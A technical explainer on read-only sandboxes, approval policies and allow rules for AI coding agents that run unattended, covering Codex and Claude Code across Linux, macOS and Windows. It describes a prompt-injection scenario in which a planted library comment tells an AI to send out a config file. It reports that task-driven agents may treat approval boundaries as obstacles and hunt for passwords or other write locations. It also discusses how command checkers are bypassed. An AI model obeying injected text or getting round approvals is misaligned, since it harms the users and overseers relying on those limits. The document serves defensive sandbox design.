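# Read-only sandboxes and approval policies for AI coding agents that run unattended

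## What are a sandbox, an approval policy and an unattended run?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. OpenAI describes Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, as running locally on the user's computer. A program on a developer's laptop or a company's build server normally has all the rights of the account that started it, so an agent can delete the project, or read the login keys in the home directory and send them to another machine. A developer at the keyboard can watch for this and stop it, but many runs have nobody watching, such as scheduled jobs and automatic checks that start whenever a colleague proposes a change to the code. An unattended run is one where nobody is available to answer the agent's questions.

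A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a command and the processes it starts can read, write or connect to. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before acting. Codex lets users set the two separately, so a user can allow commands to read files but change nothing, and turn off approval requests when nobody is there to answer them.

### How a coding agent acts on a machine

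A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines the harness as the software layer that surrounds a model with tools, sandboxes, memory, permission boundaries and feedback channels. In the survey's account, the model proposes a procedure, and the harness executes it and feeds the result into the model's next round of reasoning.

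Suppose a team schedules an agent to read its repository (the directory that holds the source code and its history) at two o'clock every night and report likely bugs. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the tools it may call. The model returns a tool call, such as a request to run `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model now has the directory names and can request a search of one of them. This continues until the model returns a message with no tool call, and the harness treats that message as the answer.

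OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, the documentation for running Codex from scripts, includes a sample log of a very short run in which the agent is asked to summarize the structure of a repository. The log records the start of a turn, the shell command `ls`, the agent's message that the repository contains docs, sdk and examples directories, and the end of the turn. The model took in 24,763 tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text) and produced 122. A search for bugs would repeat the same loop many more times.

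Every effect on the machine passes through the harness, so the harness can hold a tool call until someone approves it, or run it under restrictions. A weakness of the loop is that a command's output goes into the same conversation as the user's instructions, so the model has to distinguish text it should follow from text that is only data.

### Where harmful commands come from

Some harmful commands are mistakes. In the nightly job, the agent might run the project's test suite to confirm a suspected bug without noticing that the tests begin by emptying a database. To guard against such mistakes, OpenAI's `codex exec`, the command for non-interactive runs, requires a Git repository unless the user overrides the check. Git keeps earlier versions of files, so a developer can restore a file that the agent has damaged, but this is little help with a database or with files that Git does not track.

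Harmful commands can also come from prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in other material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. A repository contains a lot of text that its owners did not write, such as third-party libraries and their documentation, and the nightly job reads all of it. Someone could put a comment in a library telling any AI system that reads it to send the project's configuration file to an outside address. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that prompt injection can cause an agent to fetch and follow untrusted instructions. Partly for this reason, Codex's web search by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, instead of live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

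The remaining source is overreach, in which the agent exceeds its authority to finish the task. This can happen without an attacker, and even when the agent understands the task. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that it optimizes the main Codex agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. In the nightly job, an agent that could not save a test file in the project might look for somewhere else to write it, or for a password that would let it save the file there. OpenAI gives this pressure as a reason for having a separate model judge the agent's requests. OpenAI bases its argument on training incentives and doesn't measure how often agents behave this way, though a developer has little reason to invent such a tendency in its own product.

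It may be hard to tell from a log which of these produced a given command, but a limit on what commands can do works whatever the cause. More careful instructions might prevent some mistakes but would do little against a hostile comment that the model takes for an instruction. If commands cannot delete files, neither a mistake nor a hostile comment can lead to a deletion. OpenAI's *Sandbox* similarly argues that the user relies on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

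### What each control does

According to OpenAI's documentation, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do when it runs commands the model has written, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask first, for example before it leaves the sandbox.

The approval policy applies before a command starts, and the sandbox applies while it runs. Suppose the agent in the nightly job proposes to run the tests. The harness first checks whether the policy requires it to ask for approval. If not, it starts the command inside the sandbox. The sandbox's limits also apply to anything the command starts, which OpenAI notes includes tools like `git`, package managers and test runners. If the test runner tries to save a temporary file in a read-only sandbox, the operating system blocks the write, using kernel mechanisms that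 differ between macOS, Linux and Windows. The model receives the error with the rest of the output.

The approval policy determines what can happen next. Under `on-request`, the agent can request an escalation, which is permission to do something the sandbox does not allow. A person, or a reviewer agent run as a separate model call, approves or denies the request. Under `never`, the agent cannot request an escalation. Failures return straight to the model, according to a table of the policies in a mirror of OpenAI's Codex repository. The model must then find a way to do the task within its limits or report that it could not.

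With the `never` approval policy, Codex runs without asking for approval, but it doesn't gain the permissions that approval would have given. OpenAI states that the option works with every sandbox mode and that Codex does its best within the constraints the user sets. The setting's safety therefore depends on the sandbox. It gives the tightest configuration Codex offers when combined with a read-only sandbox and the loosest when combined with full access.

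| Sandbox mode | With `on-request` | With `never` |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The agent reads files and answers questions. It asks before it edits anything or uses the network. | The agent can only read, and a blocked action fails. OpenAI names this pairing for non-interactive use. |
| Workspace-write | The agent reads, edits and runs commands in the project directory and temporary directories. It asks before it writes elsewhere or uses the network. | The agent has the same reach inside the boundary. Anything beyond the boundary fails. |
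| Full access | No sandbox applies, so the usual occasions for a question disappear. A few other kinds of prompt remain. | No sandbox applies and the agent asks nothing. |

In its list of common combinations, OpenAI labels a read-only sandbox with the `never` approval policy "Read-only non-interactive (CI)". CI stands for continuous integration, the practice of running automatic checks on a project whenever its code changes.

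The documentation is less clear about commands in the read-only row, but in unattended runs they probably do execute, with the sandbox stopping them from changing anything. `codex exec` uses a read-only sandbox by default, and the sample log described above, from a run with no sandbox option set, shows `ls` running. However, the documentation currently states that a read-only agent needs approval to run any command. Taken literally, that would prevent an agent under `never` from running even `ls`.

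Full access with `on-request` can also mislead a user who expects to confirm every command, and who will see far fewer questions. In *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, Crosley (2026) points out that full access removes both of OpenAI's examples of what triggers a question, which are leaving the sandbox and using the network. Some prompts remain, such as those from rules the user has written for particular commands, or from MCP servers (separate programs that offer an agent extra tools).

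Codex has a third policy, `granular`, which shows the user chosen categories of approval request and automatically rejects the rest. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, describes how an organization's administrators can use a file called `requirements.toml` to restrict which sandbox modes and approval policies developers may select. OpenAI's own settings, published in *Running Codex safely*, allow the read-only and workspace-write modes but not full access.

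### How the defaults developed

Codex CLI began with cautious defaults. The early README in OpenAI's Codex repository, from when o4-mini was the default model, lists them as a read-only sandbox and an approval policy called `untrusted`. Codex asked the user to approve every command outside a built-in set of trusted ones such as `cat` and `ls`. Once the user approved a command, Codex ran it outside the sandbox, because OpenAI took approval to imply trust. The user's protection then depended on how well they had read the command.

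The same README already contained the combination that suits unattended work. OpenAI suggested `never` with read-only for an "exploration", in which the user is happy for the agent to read anything and never wants a prompt. In a later version, from about August 2025 judging by the models it mentions, OpenAI recommended the pairing for running many agents that answer questions in parallel in the same workspace. It did not explain why, but two likely reasons are that read-only agents cannot overwrite one another's work and that users would not want to answer prompts from many agents at once.

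The programmer Simon Willison puts research first among the tasks he gives parallel agents. By research he means work that answers a question or makes a recommendation without modifying the project in a way he plans to keep. His category is somewhat wider than OpenAI's because it allows experimental code that he later throws away, which an agent in a read-only sandbox could not save even temporarily.

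The defaults for interactive use have since loosened. According to OpenAI's documentation (2025), in October 2025 Codex still ran in a read-only sandbox and needed approval for every edit or command until the user declared a workspace trusted. OpenAI now recommends workspace-write with `on-request` for folders under version control and read-only for other folders, though Codex may still start in read-only until the user trusts the directory. Part of the reason is approval fatigue, which means that people tend to stop reading prompts when there are too many. OpenAI retired the `untrusted` policy in August 2026.

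The names are also changing. OpenAI rewrote its sandbox documentation around "permission profiles" in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a running copy of OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, which correspond to the three rows of the table above. The older `--sandbox` option still appears in the November release notes.

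For the nightly job, then, the command could look like this:

```
codex exec --sandbox read-only -c approval_policy=never \
  "Read this repository and report likely bugs, with file and line."
```

Read-only is already the default for `codex exec`, but setting it explicitly guards against a different value in someone's configuration file. The approval policy needs the longer form because `codex exec` rejects the `--ask-for-approval` option listed in OpenAI's table of combinations, as Crosley found on version 0.149.1. He warns that the job would stall at the first approval prompt if it used the interactive program with `on-request`.

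The agent can deliver its findings without write permission. According to OpenAI, Codex sends its progress messages to one output stream and only the agent's final message to the other, so the script that started the job can save that message to a file or email it to the team.

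## How does an operating system keep an agent's commands from writing?

Suppose the agent in the nightly job suspects that a function mishandles leap years and proposes running the project's tests with `pytest`, a common Python test runner. The job runs in a read-only sandbox with approvals off, so nobody reviews the command before it starts. Whether the tests can damage anything depends on how the operating system handles their attempts to write.

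### From a proposed command to an error message

To read or change a file, a program normally has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it checks each request against the user account's permissions. A sandbox adds further checks, which the harness has to set up before the command starts.

On Linux, Codex does this with a small launcher called bubblewrap, whose program file is `bwrap`. In simplified form, the harness runs something like this:

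```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --unshare-net -- bash -lc "pytest"
```

The first option gives the command read-only access to the whole disk. The second supplies a few basic devices, and the third removes network access. The command that the model proposed comes after the double dash.

`pytest` starts normally and opens the source files for reading, which the kernel allows. Many tests only call functions and compare values in memory, so they pass or fail as they would outside the sandbox. When one test tries to save a sample calendar in `/tmp`, Python makes a system call to open the file for writing. Because the location is read-only, the kernel doesn't create the file and returns an error code, which Python reports as "Read-only file system". `pytest` then records an ordinary test failure. Programs don't need special code for the sandbox, because they would get the same error from a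 write-protected memory card.

The model still receives the results of `pytest` because the read-only view applies to files, and the output travels through pipes, which are channels in memory. The harness connects these pipes to itself before it launches the command. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a sandbox of this kind that Su and Wen built for training agents. The sandbox returns the command's normal output, its error output and a code that indicates success or failure. The model then has to work out which failures come from the project and which from the sandbox.

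### Mounts, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

A mount attaches a set of files to a place in the directory tree, and it can be read-only. Normally only an administrator can change mounts, and the change affects every program on the machine. Bubblewrap avoids both problems with namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a process its own version of some part of the system. A user namespace gives an ordinary account limited administrative powers, and a mount namespace lets the account use those powers to change mounts only for the processes inside that namespace. A developer can therefore keep saving files in an editor while the same files are read-only for the agent's commands.

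For the workspace-write sandbox, Codex starts from the same read-only view, then mounts the project and temporary directories as writable. It makes a few directories inside the project read-only again, including `.git`, where Git keeps the project's history. The read-only sandbox needs none of these exceptions.

Some systems restrict the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. OpenAI warns that Ubuntu 24.04 may require an extra security profile before the sandbox works, and Docker containers can also block the sandbox. Codex can sometimes fall back on Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts file access without changing mounts.

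With Landlock, a process gives the kernel a rule set that lists directories and the actions the process may take beneath each one. Each kind of action is a separate right, so a read-only rule set can let the process read files, list directories, and run programs without letting it write to, create, or remove files. A blocked write fails with the error "Permission denied".

Landlock restricts slightly less than a read-only mount, because it can't block changes to a file's permissions, owner or timestamps. A command restricted by Landlock alone could make a private file readable by other accounts on the machine. This matters little for a search for bugs, but "read-only" can be a weaker restriction where bubblewrap is unavailable.

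Seccomp filters system calls by their type and by simple arguments such as numbers. It cannot filter by file path, because the path is stored in the program's memory, which the filter cannot read. Seccomp is therefore poorly suited to allowing writes in one directory while forbidding them in another, but it works well for blocking a whole category of calls. Codex uses it to block network calls.

*Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox with a similar division of work. Landlock enforces fixed rules about paths and network ports, and seccomp blocks some system calls outright. A supervisor program handles only the decisions that depend on what happens during the run. The paper criticizes launchers such as bubblewrap for offering limited control over system calls and no rules about which hosts a command can contact. These are reasonable complaints about a sandbox with selective permissions, but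 they matter less for a read-only sandbox with no network, because the kernel can enforce a fixed ban on writes and connections without a supervisor.

### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS includes a sandboxing system called Seatbelt, so users have nothing to install. Codex has long started commands through Apple's `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`, giving it a profile followed by the original command, as OpenAI explains in its notes on the code. A profile is a short text that lists what a process may do. A stripped-down version for read-only work might be:

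```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-exec)
(allow process-fork)
(allow file-read*)
```

The second line forbids everything that later lines do not allow. The remaining lines let the command run programs, start child processes and read files. No line allows writing or network use, so a test that tries to save a file fails with "Operation not permitted". Real profiles are longer because ordinary programs also need access to system services.

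Claude Code also uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, though, its sandboxed commands can write in the current working directory and its subdirectories, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. A user who wants something closer to Codex's read-only sandbox can list the project directory under the `denyWrite` setting. Claude Code's own editing tools follow separate permission rules.

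The two products also differ when the sandbox is unavailable. According to OpenAI, Codex refuses to run a command on macOS if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen policy, and on Linux it refuses certain policies that its fallback cannot enforce. Claude Code shows a warning by default and runs the command without a sandbox. That may be acceptable when a developer is watching, but in an unattended run nobody sees the warning until the commands have finished. Nightly jobs should use Anthropic's `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting, which turns the warning into an error.

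### The native Windows sandbox

Windows had no built-in feature that suited a coding agent. When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why OpenAI rejected the existing options. AppContainer requires an application's needs to be known in advance, which isn't possible for an agent running arbitrary developer tools. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the user's project and tools, and is missing from the Home editions of Windows. Integrity levels would have opened the project to every low-trust program on the computer.

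OpenAI combined several Windows features to restrict where its coding agent, Codex, can write. Windows keeps an access list for each file, which uses identifiers called SIDs to represent users and groups. During setup, Codex creates a SID that belongs to no real user and gives it write access to the directories the agent may change. Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted token, a record of the process's identity that makes Windows check every write twice. The account running the command must have permission to write, and so must at least one SID on a list attached to the token. That list contains the SID Codex created, the current login session and the group Everyone. Windows applies only the first check to reads.

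Wiesen doesn't describe the read-only mode separately, but the design suggests that if Codex gives the invented SID no write access, the second check would fail almost everywhere. A folder that already lets the Everyone group write could still pass both checks unless Codex adds a specific denial. Anyone relying on the read-only sandbox under Windows should probably look for such folders first.

Blocking the network was harder. The first version of the sandbox set environment variables that directed traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore them and open its own connection. The current version runs commands under separate user accounts that Codex creates, and a firewall rule blocks outbound traffic from one of them. Creating the accounts and the rule requires administrator rights. OpenAI keeps the older design as a fallback called `unelevated`, which it describes as weaker than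 the newer `elevated` sandbox.

Windows does not normally let one user read another's profile directory, so many simple reads from the separate accounts would have failed. Codex therefore grants those accounts read access to the user's profile and several system directories. It does this in the background and on a best-effort basis, so an occasional failed read may be unrelated to the policy the user chose.

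| System | Codex | Claude Code | Typical error for a blocked write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and WSL2 | Bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | Bubblewrap | "Read-only file system", or "Permission denied" under Landlock |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | "Operation not permitted" |
| Native Windows | Restricted tokens, separate accounts and a firewall rule | No sandbox | "Access is denied" |

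WSL2 is Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. The table's last column gives the usual wording, which varies between programs. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (August 2026) is the source for Claude Code's gap on native Windows.

### Why child processes inherit the limits

A test suite rarely runs as a single process. `pytest` might start `git`, a compiler or a web server, and any of these could start more programs. If the limits applied only to the first process, a test could avoid them by starting a second one.

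On Linux, a process starts another program by copying itself and then replacing the program running in the copy. The copy inherits the original's namespaces, Landlock rules and seccomp filters, and keeps them when the program is replaced. A process can add Landlock rules or seccomp filters to itself, but it cannot remove them.

Programs such as `sudo` run with administrator rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Both Codex and Su and Wen's sandbox set a kernel flag called `no_new_privs`, which prevents a process and its descendants from gaining rights by starting such a program.

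An early Linux version of Codex relied on commands inheriting the restrictions of whatever started them. According to OpenAI, the harness created a new thread inside itself, applied the Landlock and seccomp limits to that thread, and started the agent's command from there. The command was therefore restricted from its first instruction. Seatbelt profiles and Windows tokens also pass from parent to child. Wiesen describes the result as a boundary that contains every descendant of a Codex command.

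A command's sandbox restrictions pass only to the programs it starts. If the command sends a request to a program that is already running, that program carries it out with its own permissions. In Anthropic's example from WSL2, a Linux command can launch a Windows program by sending a request to the Windows host through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the socket because the Windows program would not be a child of the sandboxed command and would not inherit its restrictions.

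### The guarantee in formal terms

Su and Wen state formally what their sandbox should guarantee. Let P be the process that runs a command, together with all its descendants. Let W be the directory where the command may write, and R the set of system paths that it may read and execute. For every command that the sandbox accepts:

- writes(P) ⊆ W
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R
- net(P) = ∅
- wall(P) ≤ T

The first line means that P writes only inside W. The second limits reading to W and the system paths, and the third means that P has no network connections. The last line limits running time, and the limit was 10 seconds in the experiments.

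Su and Wen enforce the first two lines with Landlock. Each path in R gets the rights to read files, list directories and execute programs. Each path in W gets those rights plus the rights to write, create and remove files. They enforce the third line by starting the command in a new network namespace, which has no connection to the outside.

The launcher first creates the namespaces and connects the command's input to an empty source, so that no program waits for typed input. The new process then sets `no_new_privs`, checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports, installs the rules and moves to W. It starts the shell with the agent's command last, so the limits are already in force before any text from the model runs as code. A separate watchdog process ends the whole session when time runs out.

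The read-only sandbox is a special case. Let D be the project directory, which in Su and Wen's setup is the writable directory W. To make the project read-only, empty W and add D to the readable paths:

- W = ∅, so writes(P) ⊆ ∅, and therefore writes(P) = ∅
- reads(P) ⊆ R ∪ D
- net(P) = ∅

With no writable paths, the command's process can't write to any file. The Landlock rules no longer include an entry with write rights, and they list the project with read rights only. Codex's standard read-only mode allows more reading than this, because commands can read the whole disk by default.

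The set writes(P) must mean only changes to stored files, since the test results still travel through a pipe. An empty W would also block `/dev/null`, a device that discards whatever a program sends it. Shell scripts use it constantly, so practical sandboxes make a harmless exception for it. If Landlock is the only mechanism, the guarantee doesn't cover changes to a file's permissions.

Su and Wen also check each command before launch and reject it if it matches a pattern for recursive deletion or for a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine runs out of resources. Either could do harm without writing outside W. A read-only sandbox, where W is empty, makes the deletion check unnecessary but doesn't stop a fork bomb.

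### Whether commands run at all in read-only mode

OpenAI's documentation states that a read-only agent needs approval for every command. If that is correct, the tests would not start. The sample log shows `ls` running, but this is weak evidence that a command like `pytest` would run, because Codex trusted `ls` even under the old `untrusted` policy.

OpenAI says the `:read-only` profile "keeps local command execution read-only", and it defines read access as letting commands read files and list directories. The built-in help text for Codex, which the how-to site Simplified Guide reproduces, lists `read-only` as one of the policies for running shell commands that the model writes.

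In a mirror of the Codex repository, the change *fix: align core approvals with split sandbox policies* includes the function that decides what to do with a command when no specific rule covers it. Under the `on-request` approval policy with a restricted sandbox, the function allows the command without a prompt unless Codex has flagged it as dangerous or the agent has asked to leave the sandbox. According to a comment in the code, the sandbox should enforce the restrictions instead of a prompt. An earlier version of the comment named read-only as one of the restricted sandboxes.

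`pytest` should run in a read-only sandbox without an approval request, even when someone is there to answer one. It should also run under the `never` policy, which disables approval requests, because an ordinary command doesn't need approval. A command that Codex flags as dangerous normally would, so with approvals off it would presumably fail. OpenAI may have changed the function since, but its documentation for the newer permission profiles fits this reading.

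In OpenAI's October 2025 documentation, the stated approval requirement belonged to an approval preset called `read-only`. OpenAI probably carried the description over to the sandbox mode of the same name.

### What stops working without write access

Builds are the most obvious thing to fail in a read-only sandbox, because compilers write new files. Rust's build tool, for example, puts its results in a directory called `target` and stops if it cannot create it. Installing dependencies fails for the same reason.

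Caches, which store earlier results to save time, cause less predictable trouble. Python tries to save a compiled copy of each module it loads, and continues silently if it can't. `pytest` prints a warning that it could not update its cache and continues. Other tools stop if they can't write to their cache.

In a read-only sandbox, `git add` and `git commit` fail because Git can't create `index.lock`, the file that stops two programs from updating the repository at once. `git log` and `git diff` still work normally. Commits also fail in OpenAI's workspace-write sandbox, because it keeps `.git` read-only too.

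Temporary files are the biggest problem for a test suite. Many tests create a scratch directory, write a file there and read it back. Python's standard library tries several locations, then raises an error that no usable temporary directory was found, which looks like a badly configured machine. Bash may also use a temporary file when a command includes a block of text for another program to read, so a script the agent passes this way can fail before its first line runs.

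Some tools also write outside the project, and these can fail even in a workspace-write sandbox. Anthropic mentions `npm`, `terraform` and `kubectl`, and shows how to give commands write access to directories such as `~/.kube`. It lists Docker and the file-watching service `watchman` as incompatible with its sandbox, both of which depend on a background program that runs separately from the command.

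For the nightly job, the danger is a misleading report. If nine tests fail because they cannot create temporary files, an agent that misreads the errors might report nine bugs. The team can find out in advance which tests fail under the sandbox by running the suite in it without a model. In Codex, the Linux command for this is `codex sandbox linux`, followed by the command to test. The macOS equivalent can also log what the sandbox blocked. The team can then list the affected tests in the agent's instructions.

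Another solution is to let commands write temporary files but leave the project read-only. OpenAI's permission profiles should allow this with a few lines in Codex's configuration file:

```toml
default_permissions = "read-only-with-temp"

[permissions.read-only-with-temp]
extends = ":read-only"

[permissions.read-only-with-temp.filesystem]
":tmpdir" = "write"
":slash_tmp" = "write"
```

In the notation above, W now contains the temporary directories and D stays in the readable set. The job's command must also omit `--sandbox read-only`, because that option makes Codex ignore the profile and use the older settings. Leaving it in is an easy mistake to miss, since the job would still run and the tests would fail exactly as before.

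Other programs may later read what the agent's commands leave in a shared temporary directory. Bubblewrap can avoid this by giving a command a private `/tmp` in memory that disappears when the command ends. *Sandlock* goes further with a copy-on-write workspace, which captures every change a command makes and lets the user keep or discard it afterwards. A complete build could then succeed without changing the project. Codex's read-only mode blocks the writes instead, so a team would have to add such a layer itself.

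## Why does a read-only sandbox make a per-command allow list unnecessary?

An allow list names commands, or the beginnings of commands, that an agent may run without asking. Codex had a built-in one until August 2026, and several other agents let users write their own. With a read-only sandbox, the team setting up the nightly job doesn't need an allow list to protect its files, because no command in the sandbox can change them. This saves the team from having to guess which commands an agent looking for bugs will want and decide which of them are harmless.

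### Predicting what a command will do

The harness applies an allow list by comparing the text of a proposed command with the entries before anything runs. Whoever writes the list therefore has to predict, from the text alone, what every matching command will do. This is easy for `pwd`, which prints the current directory, but what many programs do depends on their arguments. `git branch` lists a repository's branches, but `git branch fix-dates` creates a new one, and an entry that permits anything beginning with `git branch` permits both. Narrower entries are possible, but whoever writes them has to know every option of every program on the list, including options that later versions add.

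Narrower entries don't help when a command's effect depends on the project's own files. When the agent in the nightly job runs `pytest`, the program executes the test code it finds in the repository. That code may change several times a day while the command stays the same. Suppose the tests only compare dates in memory on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague adds a test that begins by clearing a directory. An allow list that was right on Monday is now wrong, although nobody has edited it. `make` and `npm test` have the same problem because they run whatever the project's configuration specifies.

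The team could leave the test command off the list, but running code is a large part of an agent's work. NVIDIA's AI Red Team points out in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design. An agent doing test-driven work has to write code and run it to see the results. Allowing the test command therefore allows any program that someone can put in the repository.

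Earlier commands can also change what a later command does. In May 2026, Anthropic fixed a permission check in Claude Code that had missed how some commands affected the ones that followed, according to the *v2.1.149* release notes.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a preprint on how coding agents approve shell commands, uses s for the text of a command and σ for the state of the machine when the command runs, including the project's files, other files and the environment variables. The command's effects, Eff(s, σ), depend on both, but the checker's decision, δ(s), depends only on the text. If the same command is harmless in one state and destructive in another, the checker gives the same answer for both, so it either permits the destructive run or blocks the harmless one.

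A more elaborate checker could also examine the project's files, but no checker can be right about every program. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever write to a file. We could then find out whether any program that writes nothing ever finishes, by adding a final line that writes a file and running the checker on the result. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program finishes. A practical checker therefore has to guess about some programs or reject whatever it cannot analyse, and rejecting those programs would block many ordinary test suites.

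### Checking the effect when a command attempts it

A read-only sandbox removes the need for this prediction, because the kernel checks each write when the command attempts it. In Su and Wen's notation from the previous section, writes(P) = ∅ for a command's process and all its descendants. This holds for every s and σ, so neither the command's text nor the repository's contents affect the result.

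No command can change files in a read-only sandbox, whether it is `pwd`, `pytest` or a script that nobody has read. Sorting commands into safe and unsafe is only useful when some could do more damage than others, so the team doesn't need an allow list here. If a test tries to clear its directory, the kernel blocks the deletion and the test fails. The team also has no list to update when a colleague adds a new build tool.

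The argument is weaker for a workspace-write sandbox, where commands can change nearly everything in the project. Commands there differ in how much harm they can cause, and some harm can appear later. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, an engineering article from November 2026, gives the example of an agent that alters a locally installed copy of the code formatter Prettier. Git often ignores the directory that holds such packages, so the change might not show up in a review. If the user's editor runs Prettier on save, the altered copy would run outside the sandbox. A read-only sandbox would stop the agent from altering Prettier.

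Li tested eight production coding agents and found that every command checker passed some commands that broke a read-only policy, in 9 to 47 of 55 cases. Codex's read-only sandbox, on its own, prevented lasting file changes in every tested case. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Li counted a case against a checker if the command changed a file or started a program that the policy prohibited, but scored the sandbox only on lasting file changes. Li also chose the cases to expose weaknesses, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary command would get past a checker. The sandbox result is more useful for the nightly job because it comes from the same difficult cases, though it covers only one product on Linux.

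Command checkers also have a longer record of failures. Li counted 58 public security advisories about bypassed command approval in ten widely used agents between July 2025 and October 2026. Vendors fix these faults as they learn of them, but there have been so many that checking commands is probably hard to get right.

The best evidence for checking commands in advance is a stricter checker that Li built. It accepts only a small part of the shell language, compares each program's arguments with a specification of what that program may do, and then starts the program directly instead of passing the text to a shell. It accepted none of 4,174 attack cases. Agents using it completed 74 of 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 93 without a checker, and most of the losses came from smaller models. Checking commands in advance can evidently work much better than it does in current products. However,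 Li's proof of what approved commands can touch applies only to programs that have a specification, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one for a test suite whose code changes every day.

### Network access and MCP tools

The argument so far is about changes to files. Codex's standard read-only sandbox also turns off the network, but a user can choose either limit without the other. For code review, OpenAI suggests making source files read-only while keeping online documentation available. A command with network access could delete something on a remote server without changing any local files.

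Even then, a list of permitted commands is a poor way to control connections, for the same reason it is a poor way to control writes. A list of permitted addresses works better because it applies to whatever program tries to connect. Codex can enforce such a list through a network proxy, which is off by default. According to OpenAI, once a user turns the proxy on, commands can't reach an outside address until the user adds it to the list.

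MCP servers need separate attention because the agent does not start them as commands in its sandbox. A server connected to the team's bug tracker could close every ticket even when no command can change a file. Codex always requires approval for any MCP tool whose description marks it as destructive. This works only if the description is accurate, so it has the same weakness as judging a command by its text. It is simpler to leave unnecessary MCP servers out of the nightly job's configuration.

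Restricting writes does not limit what a command can read. An allow list of harmless-looking commands would offer little protection either, since `cat` was on Codex's old list and can print any file the account is allowed to open.

### How an allow rule widens a read-only run

Codex no longer has its built-in list, but users can still write rules for particular commands. OpenAI's *Rules* explains the format, which uses Starlark, a language similar to Python that cannot touch files while Codex evaluates the rules. A developer who is tired of approving the test command might write this:

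```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["pytest"],
    decision = "allow",
    justification = "We run the tests many times a day",
)
```

The pattern is a prefix, so this rule matches `pytest` followed by any arguments. If several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest decision.

| Decision | What OpenAI says it does | In the nightly job, with approvals off |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Runs the command outside the sandbox without a prompt | The command gets all the rights of the user account |
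| `prompt` | Asks before each matching command | Nobody can answer, so the command should fail |
| `forbidden` | Blocks the command without a prompt | The command does not run |

In Codex, an allow rule takes a command out of the sandbox. Li confirmed on version 0.171.0 that this happens even when the user has explicitly selected the read-only sandbox. The first row is easy to misread because a developer could reasonably assume that the sandbox still applies to an allowed command.

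The nightly job doesn't need an allow rule for `pytest`, which should already run inside the read-only sandbox without approval. The rule would only remove the sandbox's restrictions, letting Tuesday's test clear its directory.

OpenAI's sandbox documentation recommends these rules for workflows that need a specific exception, because a rule is often a better fit than giving the agent broader access. The example in *Rules* concerns `gh pr view`, which needs network access to display a proposed change on GitHub. That exception is fairly narrow, but one for `pytest` is much broader because `pytest` can run any code in the repository.

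NVIDIA's red team recommends that a person approve an action that would break the isolation every time it comes up, and considers a single approval that covers many later runs inadequate. An unattended run has nobody to give those approvals, which is an argument for allowing no exceptions in such runs.

A team can unintentionally give its nightly job allow rules. When a user adds a command to the allow list during an interactive session, Codex saves a rule in `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, and later runs under the same account load that file. Codex may also propose a rule when the agent asks for an escalation, and if a tired user accepts one that is too broad, it also applies to the nightly job.

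Projects can also have their own rules, in `.codex/rules/` inside the repository. Codex loads these only if the user has marked the project's configuration as trusted. But anyone who can get a change accepted into a trusted project can add a rule, and a reviewer may not realise that a short configuration file affects the sandbox of a scheduled job.

For these reasons `codex exec` has an option called `--ignore-rules`, which skips the user's and the project's rule files. OpenAI describes it as intended for controlled automation. Adding it to the nightly job gives:

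```
codex exec --ignore-rules --sandbox read-only -c approval_policy=never \
  "Read this repository and report likely bugs, with file and line."
```

The option skips `forbidden` rules along with `allow` rules. This adds little risk in a read-only run with approvals off, because a command that a rule would have blocked still can't change a file or leave the sandbox. The risk would be greater in a run with network access or a writable workspace. OpenAI's description mentions only user and project rules, so a team whose company distributes rules centrally should check whether the central rules still apply.

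A team that wants to keep its rules can first test them by running `codex execpolicy check` with the rule file and a command. Codex prints the strictest decision and the rules that matched. Running this for `pytest` and the project's build command would reveal the most likely problem, but it would miss problems with commands the team didn't think to test, so `--ignore-rules` is safer for the nightly job.

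### The retirement of the `untrusted` policy

Codex's old `untrusted` policy was an attempt to sort commands by their text, using a built-in set of trusted commands. OpenAI removed the policy in version 0.149.0 on August 20, 2026, according to Crosley, who quotes the release notes and OpenAI's description of the code change. That description also records the removal of "the known-safe command allowlist". Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026), an independent record of software releases, lists the policy's removal in a test version from the same day.

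The remaining policies are `on-request`, `never` and `granular`. Crosley advises most users to replace `untrusted` with `on-request` and keep their current sandbox mode. Users with a read-only sandbox lose no protection for their files by switching.

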